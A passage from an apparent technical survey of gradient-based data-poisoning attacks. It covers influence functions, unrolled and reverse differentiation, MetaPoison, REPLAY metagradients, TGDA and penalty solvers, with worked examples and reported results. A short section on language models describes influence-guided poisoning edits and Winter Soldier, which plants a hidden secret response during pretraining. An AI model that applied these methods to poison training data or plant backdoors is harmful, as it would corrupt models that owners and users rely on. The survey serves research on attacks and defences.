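The retraining figures are noisy because Bae and colleagues removed only 20 training examples per network. They also chose the examples at random, whereas Basu and colleagues chose the most influential ones, whose effects should be easier to detect. That may explain why LeNet scored 0.83 in one study and 0.32 in the other. Basu and colleagues found that retraining from scratch and from the trained parameters gave similar results, while Bae and colleagues found a large gap. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023)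 also re-examined how researchers validate the estimates.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions estimate a different quantity, rather than being fragile. This is a good defence when the aim is to find mislabelled examples in an existing model's training data. They extend it to data poisoning, where it is less convincing because a victim who trains from scratch can end up with a network far from the attacker's copy. The defence is more convincing when the victim fine-tunes a model that the attacker also has.

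An attack does not need accurate predictions of the loss. A small enough step raises the loss as long as the estimated gradient is less than 90 degrees from the true one. Neither study measured this angle, so low correlations don't prove that influence attacks on deep networks must fail. But with correlations this low, an attacker cannot trust the estimates without retraining to check that the loss rose.

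### Language models and influence-guided edits

Work on language models still relies on approximate curvature. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses damped EK-FAC, a relative of KFAC, and follows Bae and colleagues in treating the result as an estimate of the proximal Bregman response. Researchers disagree about how much the approximation matters. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) argues for more accurate curvature estimates. But Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, report that simple first-order approximations match or outperform standard influence functions and run more than 20 times faster. They wanted to identify the data behind unintended behaviours, which does not require predicting the exact effect of changing that data.

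Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the estimates by retraining small GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data. Examples with high influence scores were relevant on average but did not always have the linguistic or factual property under study. *Delta-Influence* reports that current methods, including EK-FAC, often fail to trace a poisoned model's abnormal behaviour to the training points responsible.

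Influence scores can also guide changes to the training data. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses them defensively, to find training text that makes a language model toxic and suppress its effect during training. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) uses them to compute small edits to existing training documents that push a model towards a chosen behaviour. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, editing 0.2% of the training data could compete with inserting explicit poison, and the edits transferred between architectures.

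The results for language models are weaker. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), Infusion changed behaviour reliably only in vision tasks, and the effect of its edits on transformers and language models faded with longer training. The paper also cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting language-model data. Infusion's edits also target particular behaviours, so they are not evidence that influence functions can guide an attack on a language model's overall accuracy.

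## Gradients through the training run: unrolling, reversal and replay

Unrolling differentiates the training run itself, so it does not need to assume that training ends at a minimum. Each update is a simple function of the previous parameters and the data, so an attacker can apply the chain rule to one update after another. This gives the derivative of the model that training returns, even if training has not converged.

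### Forward differentiation

Suppose the learner runs gradient descent with step size η:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇J(x, θₜ),

where x again stands for the features of a poisoned point. Changing x affects θₜ₊₁ in two ways. It changes the gradient at step t, and it has already changed θₜ through the earlier steps. Differentiating the update gives both effects:

dθₜ₊₁/dx = (I − ηHₜ) · dθₜ/dx − ηMₜ,

where Hₜ and Mₜ are the Hessian and the mixed derivative at θₜ. Forward differentiation starts with dθ₀/dx = 0, because the initial parameters do not depend on the data, and then updates this derivative alongside the parameters.

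In the regression example with u = 1 and v = −2, the training gradient is 6θ − 3. A step size of 0.1 therefore gives

θₜ₊₁ = 0.4θₜ + 0.3,

dθₜ₊₁/du = 0.4 · dθₜ/du − 0.1(2θₜ + 2).

Starting from θ = 0, the first steps are as follows. The hypergradient is the product of the two columns before it.

| Steps | Slope θ | dθ/du | Derivative of outer loss, 5(θ − 1) | Hypergradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
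| 1 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −3.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.42 | −0.34 | −2.90 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.47 | −0.42 | −2.66 | 1.12 |
| Trained to the minimum | 0.50 | −0.50 | −2.50 | 1.25 |

The last row agrees with the implicit hypergradient from the previous section.

With p parameters and d poisoned coordinates, dθ/dx contains p × d numbers, and each training step takes d Hessian-vector products. The memory required does not grow with the length of the run. The added computation is acceptable when differentiating with respect to a single learning rate, but even one poisoned image of 784 pixels makes training take several hundred times as much work.

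### Reverse differentiation

Reverse differentiation starts at the end of the run and works backwards. It keeps a vector a, the derivative of the outer loss with respect to the parameters at the current step. At the end of training, a equals b, the gradient of the validation loss. Each step back changes it to

aₜ = (I − ηHₜ)aₜ₊₁,

and the hypergradient is the sum of the contributions from all the updates:

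dL/dx = −η Σ aₜ₊₁ᵀMₜ.

For three steps of the regression example, a starts at −2.66 and shrinks to −1.06 and then −0.43. The third update contributes 0.76 to the hypergradient, the second 0.28 and the first 0.09. Up to rounding, these add up to the same 1.12 as before.

One backward pass gives the hypergradient for every coordinate of every poisoned point, and it takes only a small multiple of the training time. But it uses the parameters from every training step, from last to first, so the simplest version has to store all of them, which means p × T numbers for p parameters and T steps. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied the forward and reverse procedures for tuning hyperparameters and related them to the two standard ways of computing gradients in recurrent neural networks.

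Automatic differentiation software can do all this without derivation by hand, but if the attacker applies it to a whole training run, it stores the intermediate result of every operation. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this would take terabytes of memory even for a toy network trained on MNIST digits. Storing only the state after each update, and differentiating through one update at a time, takes far less memory, but still too much for a large network trained for thousands of steps.

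### Truncation error

Attackers often save memory and time by unrolling only a few steps. In the example, the three-step hypergradient is 1.12, which is 11% below the implicit value of 1.25 at the minimum. If the victim also stops after three steps, 1.12 is exactly right and 1.25 is wrong, but if the victim trains to the end, 1.12 underestimates the effect of the poison.

Another option is to train the model fully and differentiate through only the last few steps. In the example, this gives 0.75 for one step, 1.05 for two and 1.17 for three. The series for H⁻¹ in the previous section gave the same values because, near a minimum, a short unroll and a short series are the same computation, with the step size in place of the scaling factor.

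Like the series, short unrolls are therefore less accurate in flat directions. In a direction with curvature h, K steps miss a fraction (1 − ηh)ᴷ of the response. This fraction is only 0.4ᴷ in the example, but it shrinks slowly as K grows when h is small.

Truncation can thus change the direction of the hypergradient as well as its length. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, the full response is 100 times the mixed derivative, but a two-step unroll with a step size of 0.1 gives only 0.2 times the mixed derivative. A short unroll misses nearly all of the response in the flat directions, which Koh and Liang's attack on the dog and fish classifier exploited.

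### Running the updates backwards

Back-gradient optimization recovers earlier parameters from later ones instead of storing the training run. Domke proposed the idea in 2012 for energy-based models. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) developed it for tuning hyperparameters, and Muñoz-González and colleagues then used it for poisoning.

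In the regression example, the update θₜ₊₁ = 0.4θₜ + 0.3 has the inverse

θₜ = (θₜ₊₁ − 0.3)/0.4.

Starting from the final slope of 0.468, this recovers 0.42, 0.30 and 0. Each step back divides by 0.4, which multiplies any error by 2.5. If the attacker rounded the final slope to 0.47, the reversed run would end at 0.031 instead of 0. A single-precision number has about seven significant digits, and 18 steps back would lose them all. Training brings different starting points together, so reversing it drives nearby points apart, and errors grow faster when training converges faster.

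Plain gradient descent is also harder to reverse for neural networks. To undo a step, the attacker has to add back the gradient at the earlier parameters, which are unknown. The regression update is linear, so the attacker can solve for these parameters directly, but this doesn't work for a neural network because its update is nonlinear.

The algorithm printed in Muñoz-González and colleagues' paper instead uses the gradient at the later parameters. In the example, it recovers slopes of 0.45, 0.42 and 0.37 rather than the true 0.42, 0.30 and 0, which gives a hypergradient of 1.21 rather than 1.12. The error brings the estimate closer to the fully trained value of 1.25 here, because the recovered slopes stay closer to the minimum, but this isn't guaranteed for a network.

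Momentum makes it possible to invert a training step explicitly. Gradient descent with momentum keeps a velocity, a running average of past steps, and moves the parameters along it. The attacker can subtract the last move to recover the earlier parameters, compute the gradient there, and use it to undo the change in velocity. Maclaurin and colleagues use this method to reverse stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient on a small batch of data.

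The reversal is exact only if the arithmetic has no rounding error. Each training step multiplies the velocity by a decay factor, and the reversal divides by it. With a factor of 0.9, 100 divisions would magnify a rounding error almost 38,000 times. Maclaurin and colleagues therefore store the digits that each multiplication would lose. At the same decay factor, this takes about 0.15 bits per parameter and step instead of 32, which cuts memory by a factor of about 200. Engstrom and colleagues object that the method needs parameters in a fixed-precision format, which current large-scale training does not support.

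### The experiments of 2017

Muñoz-González and colleagues unrolled between 60 and 200 steps, depending on the model and task. They optimized one poisoned point at a time, starting from copies of training points with changed labels. Their attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm. The table shows the results of their indiscriminate attacks. Adaline is a linear classifier trained with squared error.

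| Task | Learner | Clean training points | Poisoned points | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase emails | Logistic regression, Adaline | 100 | up to 20 | up to 30% |
| Spambase emails | Network with 10 hidden units | 100 | up to 20 | up to 25% |
| MNIST, ten digits | Logistic regression | 1,000 | up to 60 | almost doubled |
| MNIST, digits 1, 5 and 6 | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 | from 2% to 4.3% |
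| MNIST, digits 1, 5 and 6 | Convolutional network | 1,000 | 10 | no significant increase |

On a ransomware detection task the same size as the spam task, the small network was about as vulnerable as the linear models. The optimization contributed to the damage along with the wrong labels, since ten randomly mislabelled images raised the error of logistic regression only to 2.1% on the three-digit task.

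The convolutional network had more than 450,000 parameters, and the attack differentiated through all of them. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe this as the first attack to poison a deep network end to end, without a surrogate model, but the attack failed. The poisoned images looked unchanged, and they damaged logistic regression no more than random label flips did. Images poisoned to attack logistic regression had no effect on the network.

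They suggest that deep networks may be more resilient to poisoning, but note that they had not tested this extensively. The experiment does not show whether the result reflects resilience or a weak attack, because the budget was below 1%, the attack optimized each point separately, and the reversal was approximate. Later attacks on deep networks succeeded, though with larger budgets or narrower goals.

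### Short unrolls over many networks

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) takes nearly the opposite approach, unrolling only two steps but from many different networks. Its main attack is targeted. It slightly alters some training images, leaving their labels correct, so that a network trained from scratch misclassifies one chosen test image.

The attacker keeps 24 networks at different stages of training. To update the poison, the attacker copies each network, trains the copy for two steps on data that includes the poison, and differentiates the attack loss through those steps. The attacker then updates the poison using the average of the 24 gradients. Each original network trains for one more epoch (a pass through the data), unaffected by the poison's updates. A network that reaches the last stage starts again from new random parameters.

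Huang and colleagues give two reasons for unrolling so few steps. First, they cite a proof that truncation error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, and earlier evidence that numerical error grows with the number of steps. The proof holds only under certain conditions, and an exponential decrease can still be slow, as the flat directions above show. Their second reason is more persuasive for poisoning: an exact gradient for one network can make the poison overfit to that network.

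Their experiments support this second reason. Poison made with a single network was ineffective. With 24 networks, restarting them from new random parameters raised the success rate from 51% to 60%. Poison made with one unrolled step was less effective than poison made with two. Two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve worked slightly better.

The two-step loss is nevertheless a poor measure of progress. In one test, it stopped falling after about 25 updates of the poison, but the attack on fully trained victims kept improving up to 200 updates. An effect too small to change the prediction within two steps can still change it when repeated throughout training. An attacker therefore has to train models to completion to find out how good the poison is.

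With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images altered, the targeted attack succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the network and the classes. When Huang and colleagues made the attack indiscriminate by replacing the single target with random batches of held-out images, the poison raised the overall error by only a few percentage points. They suggest that lowering accuracy on many images at once constrains the poison more than changing one prediction does. They also allowed only small changes to color and pixel values, so the weak result does not show that two steps are too few for an indiscriminate attack.

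Making 500 poisoned images with MetaPoison took about 6 GPU-hours. *Witches' Brew* (2020), which introduces a gradient-matching attack, estimates that this required as much computation as 8,640 epochs of ordinary training, plus more than 250 epochs to prepare the networks. Each victim in the MetaPoison experiments trained for 200 epochs, so 8,640 epochs would have been enough to train about 43 victims.

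### REPLAY: storing a few states and recomputing the rest

Engstrom and colleagues return to differentiating the whole training run. Their algorithm, REPLAY, computes the hypergradient, which they call a metagradient. It stores a few states from the run and recovers the others by rerunning training from the nearest earlier stored state. Each state contains the parameters and anything else the optimizer keeps, such as velocities.

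The simplest version would store every second state and recompute the others, halving the memory but adding half a training run of computation. REPLAY applies this idea recursively. It divides the run into k segments and stores only the state at the start of each. It then goes through the segments from last to first, dividing each into k smaller segments in the same way until it reaches a short stretch of consecutive states to differentiate through.

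With eight states, numbered 0 to 7, and k = 2, the first run stores states 0 and 4. REPLAY then trains from state 4 to state 6, stores state 6, and takes one more step to reach state 7. After differentiating through these states, it deletes 6 and 7 and recovers state 5 from state 4. It handles states 3 to 0 in the same way, starting from state 0.

For T steps, REPLAY stores about k logₖT states and trains the model 1 + logₖT times, so k controls the trade-off between memory and computation. The attack on CIFAR-10 described below trains on 40,000 images in batches of 250 for 12 epochs, which makes 1,920 updates. REPLAY would store at most 88 states and run training three times with k = 44, compared with about 22 states and 12 runs with k = 2.

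The table compares the four ways of computing the hypergradient through a full run.

| Method | Computation | Values stored | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Grows with the number of poisoned coordinates d | p × d | Far too slow for images |
| Reverse, storing every state | A small multiple of training | p × T | Memory |
| Reversing the updates | A small multiple of training | Little more than p | Rounding errors |
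| REPLAY | 1 + logₖT training runs, plus the backward pass | p × k logₖT | Requires repeatable training |

REPLAY avoids the instability of reversal because it only runs training forwards. In the regression example, each replayed step multiplies a small error in a stored slope by 0.4, whereas each reversed step would multiply it by 2.5.

Replayed training must, however, reproduce the original run. If the second run shuffled the data differently, it would reach different states, and the backward pass would combine derivatives from two different runs. Engstrom and colleagues therefore fix the data order, the random image changes used for data augmentation, and every other source of randomness. These choices stay fixed only while they compute one metagradient, and the victim can train with different ones.

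### Metasmoothness

An exact gradient is useful only if it stays roughly correct for changes as large as the attacker wants to make. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard network training, the metagradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful. They attribute this to the outer problem itself, where a tiny change to the data can completely change the gradient.

Optimization theory calls a function smooth if its gradient cannot change too fast. Engstrom and colleagues adapt this idea to training. Let f(z) be the outer loss after training on data z, let v be a direction in which to change the data (unrelated to the response v in the regression example), and let h be a small step. The estimated slope is

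Δ(z) = (f(z + hv) − f(z))/h,

and the metasmoothness of f at z in direction v is

S = |Δ(z + hv) − Δ(z)|/h.

Despite the name, a lower S means a smoother function. Computing S takes three training runs and no metagradients, so errors in the metagradient code cannot affect it.

In the regression example with h = 0.1, training to the minimum at u = 1, 1.1 and 1.2 gives outer losses of 0.625, 0.754 and 0.889. The slope rises from 1.29 to 1.35, so S is about 0.6. Because the slope barely changes, a gradient step of this size has about the effect the attacker expects.

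It is hard to say what counts as a low S for a network, so Engstrom and colleagues also define an empirical score between −1 and 1, where higher means smoother. It measures whether each trained parameter keeps moving in the same direction across the same three runs, and gives more weight to parameters that move further between the first and third. For example, if one of two parameters moves by 3 in total without turning back, and the other turns back and ends up 1 away from where it began, the score is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

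They measured the score for a ResNet-9 network on CIFAR-10, adding random changes to 1,000 training images. Standard training was not metasmooth. Batch size made a difference, and so did these changes to the network:

- making the layers wider
- moving batch normalization, which rescales the values within each batch, from after the activation functions to before them
- scaling down the output of the final layer.

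For the poisoning attack, they also replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, with average pooling. This helps, plausibly because a tiny change to an image can alter which value is largest, while an average changes gradually.

The smoothest networks were nearly as accurate as the best ones. The score also predicted how much gradient ascent on the training images could raise the validation loss, which is the best evidence that it measures something useful. But the score covers only one direction from one starting point, and a smooth outer problem can still have poor local maxima, as the regression example does.

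### The CIFAR-10 attack

Engstrom and colleagues used 40,000 CIFAR-10 images for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Their attacker could replace 1,000 of the training images, or 2.5%, and started from the originals. At each step, the attacker trained a new network on the current data, computed the metagradient of the loss on a batch of validation images, and moved every poisoned value by a fixed amount in the direction of the metagradient's sign. It then clipped the pixels to the valid range from 0 to 1.

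The attack optimized labels as well as pixels. A poisoned label could be any probability distribution over the ten classes, so an image could be labeled as partly frog and partly ship.

| Attack | Learner | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metagradients | Metasmooth network | 92% | 78% |
| Metagradients | Standard version of the network | 92.8% | 82.6% |
| Gradient Canceling | As tested by Engstrom and colleagues | 92% | Less than 1 point lower |

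A loss of 14 points from poisoning 2.5% of the data is large for an indiscriminate attack on a deep network. The poisoned network did worse than a single-layer network trained on clean data, which reaches 83%. Engstrom and colleagues evaluated each version of the poison by training a new network from random parameters, with the data in a new order, so the result did not depend on one lucky run. The attack could easily have failed this test, because its gradient was computed for one fixed run.

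Gradient Canceling first picks bad parameters and then looks for poison that makes training settle there. The original paper on the method reported larger drops in accuracy, and Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their own requirement that poisoned pixels stay within the valid range. That requirement is reasonable for an attacker who submits ordinary image files. Their comparison shows that metagradients are much stronger under this limit, but not how the two methods would compare without it.

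The second row of the table matters most for a real attack, because an attacker cannot make the victim use a metasmooth network. The same poison still lowered the standard network's accuracy by 10.2 points, so most of the damage carried over. But the standard network closely resembled the one the attacker had used, and Engstrom and colleagues do not report results for a different architecture. Huang and colleagues tested transfer between architectures for their targeted attack. Poison made on ResNet20 worked well on VGG13, but the reverse was much less effective.

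### What the attack requires

The attacker in this experiment needs the training data, the training procedure and a large set of clean validation images, but not the test images. The attacker must also be able to replace existing training points and label the replacements freely, with no limit on how strange the images look. Engstrom and colleagues fix which 1,000 images are replaced and note that an attacker could also choose these, so a stronger version of the attack may exist.

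The experiment does not test the poison against data sanitization. A filter might catch images that look nothing like the rest of their class, and allowing only one class per image might weaken the attack by excluding mixed labels. An attacker who knew the filter could restrict the feasible set to images that pass it, as Koh and colleagues did for linear models, but the experiment does not show how much damage would remain.

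Computation is the other obstacle. Besides the repeated training runs, each metagradient requires differentiating through a backward pass, which takes two to three times as many operations as the backward pass itself. The current implementation also needs 32-bit formats, and cannot use the specialized software that speeds up ordinary training. Each update of the poison therefore takes as much computation as several complete trainings, and the updates have to run one after another. For a small network that trains for 12 epochs, this is affordable. (The list of settings for the attack gives 18 epochs, which would raise the computation by half.)

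Engstrom and colleagues also computed metagradients for models with up to two billion parameters, but they used them to select training data. This does not show that the attack would lower the accuracy of a model that large. The poisoning evidence comes from one dataset and one family of networks.

### Unrolling for text

Engstrom and colleagues suggest that owners of text could use metagradients to stop others from training on it without permission. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) has a similar aim for distillation, in which someone trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger one. The owner of the stronger model alters those outputs so that the student learns less from them.

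Text consists of discrete tokens (words or parts of words), so the owner cannot adjust it in small steps along a gradient. One of the paper's methods instead differentiates the student's test loss through training with respect to the vector that represents each token. To estimate how much swapping a token would raise that loss, it multiplies this derivative by the replacement's vector minus the current token's vector. The method makes the swap with the highest estimate, then repeats.

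Like influence estimates, these are linear extrapolations, and they can be badly wrong for a change as large as a swapped word. Checking a few of the most promising swaps by retraining would catch such errors, but would require one training run per swap.

*Winter Soldier* (2025) avoids differentiating through training. It plants a secret response in a language model during pretraining without including the secret text in the data. The attacker takes a trained model and searches for token sequences whose training gradient resembles the one the secret text would produce. To make the search differentiable, the attacker optimizes a probability distribution over tokens at each position, then samples the poison from it. This takes much less computation than unrolling, but the match holds only for the attacker's model, and the victim's parameters change throughout pretraining.

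## Total-gradient and penalty methods for neural networks

An attacker who retrains the model after every change to the poison spends most of the computation on training. Total-gradient and penalty methods instead keep one copy of the model and update it together with the poison.

### Total gradient descent ascent

Total gradient descent ascent (TGDA) alternates between an attacker's step and a learner's step, like the gradient descent-ascent that fails on this problem. The difference is that the attacker follows the total derivative of the outer loss, which includes the effect of the poison on training. The algorithm dates from 1974, and Lu and colleagues applied it to poisoning neural networks. With step sizes α and β, the updates are

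Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ − α · bᵀH⁻¹M,

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − β∇J(D ∪ Pₜ, θₜ).

The attacker's step uses the implicit hypergradient but computes b, H and M at the current parameters θₜ instead of fully trained ones. The hypergradient is therefore only approximate while the model is still adjusting to the latest poison.

In the regression example, v = −2, u stays between 1 and 2, and the starting point is u = 1 with the clean slope of 1. The attacker's first step changes nothing because the clean model has no validation loss and b is zero. After that, each row of the table shows one step by the learner with β = 0.1 and the total gradient that the attacker then follows with α = 0.4.

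| Position u | Slope after one learner's step | Slope after full training | Total gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 1.34 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 1.29 |
| 1.86 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.30 |
| 2.00 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 1.21 |

The attack never fully trains the model on the current poison, so the first total gradient is 0.85 instead of the exact 1.25. The gradient still has the right sign, and the attack reaches the best position, u = 2.

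For a neural network, Lu and colleagues compute s = H⁻¹b with conjugate gradients and Hessian-vector products, as in work on influence functions. They reduce computation mainly through the way they produce the poison.

### Generating the poison with a second network

Lu and colleagues do not optimize poisoned images directly. They train a generator, a second network that takes a clean image and its label and returns an altered image with the same label. If φ denotes the generator's parameters, the hypergradient with respect to φ is

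−d/dφ [sᵀ∇J(D ∪ P(φ), θ)],

with s and θ held fixed. One linear solve and one backward pass therefore update the generator for every poisoned point at once. Lu and colleagues report that the running time does not grow with the budget, whereas attacks that optimize points one at a time take longer with each added point.

The attack first trains the generator to reproduce its input, so that the poison starts out looking like clean data. This pretraining also made the attack more damaging. Without it, the attack lowered MNIST accuracy by 0.26 percentage points instead of 2.79 for logistic regression, and by 0.41 instead of 1.11 for a convolutional network. But the attack sets no explicit limit on how much an image may change, and the poison made against logistic regression was visibly distorted.

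### Results in 2022

Lu and colleagues used the full ten-class MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets, with 70% of the training images kept for training and 30% used for validation. The poison budget was 3%, or about 1,260 images for MNIST. After the attack, they trained a model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data. The table gives the resulting drop in test accuracy, in percentage points, and the attack's running time. The earlier attack is back-gradient optimization on MNIST and an indiscriminate version of MetaPoison on CIFAR-10.

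| Data and learner | Clean accuracy | Label flips | Earlier attack | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 (27 h) | 2.79 (1.1 h) |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 (239 h) | 1.50 (15 h) |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 (2,153 h) | 1.11 (75 h) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | 1.13 (35 h) | 4.29 (42 h) |
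| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 2.05 (108 h) | 5.54 (162 h) |

TGDA more than doubled the error rate of the MNIST convolutional network and of ResNet-18, although the drops in accuracy look small. Back-gradient optimization did little damage here, although it had worked on 1,000 MNIST images. Lu and colleagues found that attacks weaken as the training set grows, even when the poison remains 3% of it, so results from small subsets can overstate how well an attack works on larger ones.

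ResNet-18 was too large for the basic algorithm, so Lu and colleagues split the data into eight parts and ran a separate attack on each, using eight GPUs. They say that poisoning deep models or larger datasets still takes a lot of computation, and regret that the accuracy drop is not much larger than the budget. The later REPLAY attack did much more damage with a slightly smaller budget, but its attacker could also replace clean images.

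Even on MNIST, the attacks were not the strongest possible. With the same budget, poison made against the convolutional network lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 3.22 points, while poison made against logistic regression itself lowered it by 2.79 points. Poison made against logistic regression transferred poorly, lowering the accuracy of the convolutional network by only 0.27 points.

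Three defences that remove 3% of the training points had limited effect. Filtering out points with high training loss or high influence left the convolutional network's accuracy drop almost unchanged. Sever, which filters out points with outlying gradients, reduced that drop from 1.11 to 0.98 percentage points and the drop for logistic regression from 2.79 to 2.13. Most of the damage remained in both cases, although Lu and colleagues call the reduction significant.

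### Replacing training with a penalty

Penalty methods treat the poison and the model's parameters as variables in a single problem. They let the parameters depart from what training would return, but subtract a penalty for doing so. One version penalizes the training gradient, which is zero when training has finished:

maximize L(V, θ) − (γ/2)‖∇J(D ∪ P, θ)‖² over P and θ.

The other penalizes the gap between the training loss at θ and the lowest training loss attainable on the same data:

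maximize L(V, θ) − γ[J(D ∪ P, θ) − min over θ′ of J(D ∪ P, θ′)] over P and θ.

Methods that use this gap are value-function methods. In both versions, the weight γ sets how strictly the solver requires the parameters to be ones that training would produce. If γ is too low, the solver returns parameters that no learner would reach and overstates the damage. The table shows this for the poisoned point (2, −2) in the regression example, where training gives a slope of 0.111 and an outer loss of 1.98.

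| Weight γ | Gradient penalty: slope | Gradient penalty: outer loss | Gap penalty: slope | Gap penalty: outer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 2.24 | −1.000 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 0.106 | 2.00 | 0.059 | 2.21 |
| 100 | 0.111 | 1.98 | 0.106 | 2.00 |

The objective has no maximum when the weight is below about 0.06 for the gradient penalty or 0.56 for the gap penalty. When the weight is very large, the penalty dominates and the solver makes slow progress on the outer loss. Solvers therefore usually start with a small weight and raise it.

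The gradient penalty is stronger than the gap penalty in the table only because the Hessian is 9. If the parameters are a distance δ from the minimum in a direction with curvature h, the gap penalty is γhδ²/2 and the gradient penalty is γh²δ²/2. In a flat direction with h = 0.01, the gradient penalty is a hundred times weaker than the gap penalty, so the solver can move far from the trained parameters with little penalty. The gradient penalty is also zero at saddle points and maxima of the training loss, where the gap is usually positive.

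### A hypergradient without a linear solve

Mehra and Hamm (2019) use the gradient penalty in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*. Their algorithm takes several steps on θ, then one on the poison, and repeats until the combined gradient falls below a tolerance. It then multiplies γ by 1.1, tightens the tolerance and continues.

The method recovers the implicit hypergradient without solving Hs = b. For fixed poison, the best θ in the penalized problem satisfies

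b − γH∇J = 0,

so γ∇J equals H⁻¹b, the vector s that the linear solve would have produced. The derivative of the penalty with respect to the poison is then −bᵀH⁻¹M. In the regression example with γ = 1, the remaining training gradient is −0.526, which gives a hypergradient with respect to v of −1.05. The exact value is −0.99, and the difference arises because θ is 0.053 instead of 0.111.

Each step on θ still requires the Hessian-vector product H∇J. Unlike in reverse differentiation, memory use does not grow with the number of steps. Mehra and Hamm prove that the algorithm approaches a point satisfying the KKT conditions of the single-level problem, provided the constraint gradients are linearly independent there. For a network, such a point can be a saddle of the training loss. They therefore add a small multiple of the training loss to the function minimized in the steps on θ, which has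 the same effect as damping the Hessian, and later fade this term out.

Their main poisoning experiment was a targeted attack on a classifier of dogs and fish. The attacker added one image with a limited alteration and tried to make the classifier misclassify one chosen test image. Under the same limit, the penalty method succeeded more often than an earlier attack that only moved the poison towards the target in feature space. But the learner retrained only a softmax layer on fixed features from an InceptionV3 network, so the inner problem was convex.

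Mehra and Hamm also ran an untargeted attack on MNIST, where the penalty method did better than reverse differentiation and about as well as approximately solving the linear system. Its advantage was clearest on a different task, learning which training labels to trust. On a set of house-number images with 25% of the labels wrong, it reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with 80.1% for the approximate linear solve. The evidence that penalties improve poisoning attacks on deep networks is much weaker.

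*Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* keeps the inner problem but adds a squared penalty on the parameters, which makes the trained model unique, and smooths kinks such as the one in the hinge loss. The outer loss can still have kinks, so the algorithm samples gradients at nearby points. It gradually removes the penalty and the smoothing. The paper proves convergence to stationary points under local conditions, but only for convex inner problems. Its attack on regression responses is therefore closer to the convex attacks of earlier sections than to poisoning a network.

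### BOME and the value gap

BOME, a general bilevel solver from 2022, uses the gap penalty and needs only first derivatives. It estimates the lowest training loss by training a temporary copy of the model for a few steps on the current data. It then holds the copy's parameters fixed and updates both the poison and the original model, choosing the penalty weight at each step so that the gap keeps shrinking.

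The estimate of the lowest training loss is too high if the copy has not finished training. In the regression example with the point (2, −2), one gradient step of size 0.1 moves the copy's slope from 1 to 0.2, which gives an estimated gap of 3.52 for the original model instead of the true 3.56. The error is small here because the training loss curves steeply. A few steps recover much less of the gap in flat directions. But unlike the Hessian-based methods, BOME does not solve a linear system, so a singular Hessian cannot make it fail.

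In 2026, *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* used BOME to attack learned world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action.

### Comparing the solvers

Liao and colleagues compared these approaches on the poisoning task from 2022, again with a 3% budget. They ran TGDA first with its original linear solve, then with a KFAC approximation of the Hessian. For a network layer with 784 inputs and 100 outputs, the relevant block of the Hessian has about 6 billion entries. KFAC approximates it with a 784 × 784 matrix built from the layer's inputs and a 100 × 100 matrix built from the gradients at its outputs. Inverting these two matrices gives an approximate solution to Hs = b without iteration.

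The table shows the drop in test accuracy in percentage points, averaged over five runs, and the time each attack took.

| Data and learner | TGDA | TGDA with KFAC | BOME | Label flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 2.78 (0.7 h) | 5.40 (0.4 h) | 2.22 (0.4 h) | 1.52 |
| MNIST, multilayer network | 1.48 (7.3 h) | 3.99 (3.2 h) | 1.63 (3.0 h) | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 2.04 (21.5 h) | 3.44 (6.2 h) | 2.15 (5.9 h) | 0.17 |

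KFAC did the most damage in all three tests, and BOME roughly matched the original TGDA in less time. This is good evidence that the exact Hessian is not worth computing here. It is less clear why an approximation should do almost twice as much damage, even to logistic regression, where the implicit formula is reliable. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the linear solver, which they say has the same weakness as a short series when it is stopped early. In their test on a linear regression with 500 parameters and 100 data points, the relative error was 7.8% after ten conjugate gradient iterations and 0.8% with KFAC. But that test favours KFAC, which matches the Hessian of a linear regression apart from sampling error. Damping and step sizes may also explain part of the improvement.

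The MNIST results for TGDA closely match those from 2022, but the CIFAR-10 results do not. On CIFAR-10, TGDA lowered accuracy by 2.04 points in the rerun and by 4.29 points originally. Even the KFAC attack in the rerun did less damage than the original TGDA attack. The clean networks also differed, with 64.3% accuracy in the rerun and 69.4% in 2022. Liao and colleagues used different learning rates and describe their generator as starting from random noise instead of clean images. The table therefore compares solvers fairly within one implementation, but does not measure the strongest attack available.

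Simpler methods can compete with bilevel solvers when the attacker can alter every training image. Liao and colleagues limited each change to 25/255 of the pixel range and trained a convolutional network on the altered CIFAR-10 images. The network's accuracy fell from 87% to 23% with a KFAC-based attack and to 26% with BOME. The simpler Error-Min attack reduced it to 22% and took less than half an hour, compared with 3.8 hours for the KFAC-based attack.

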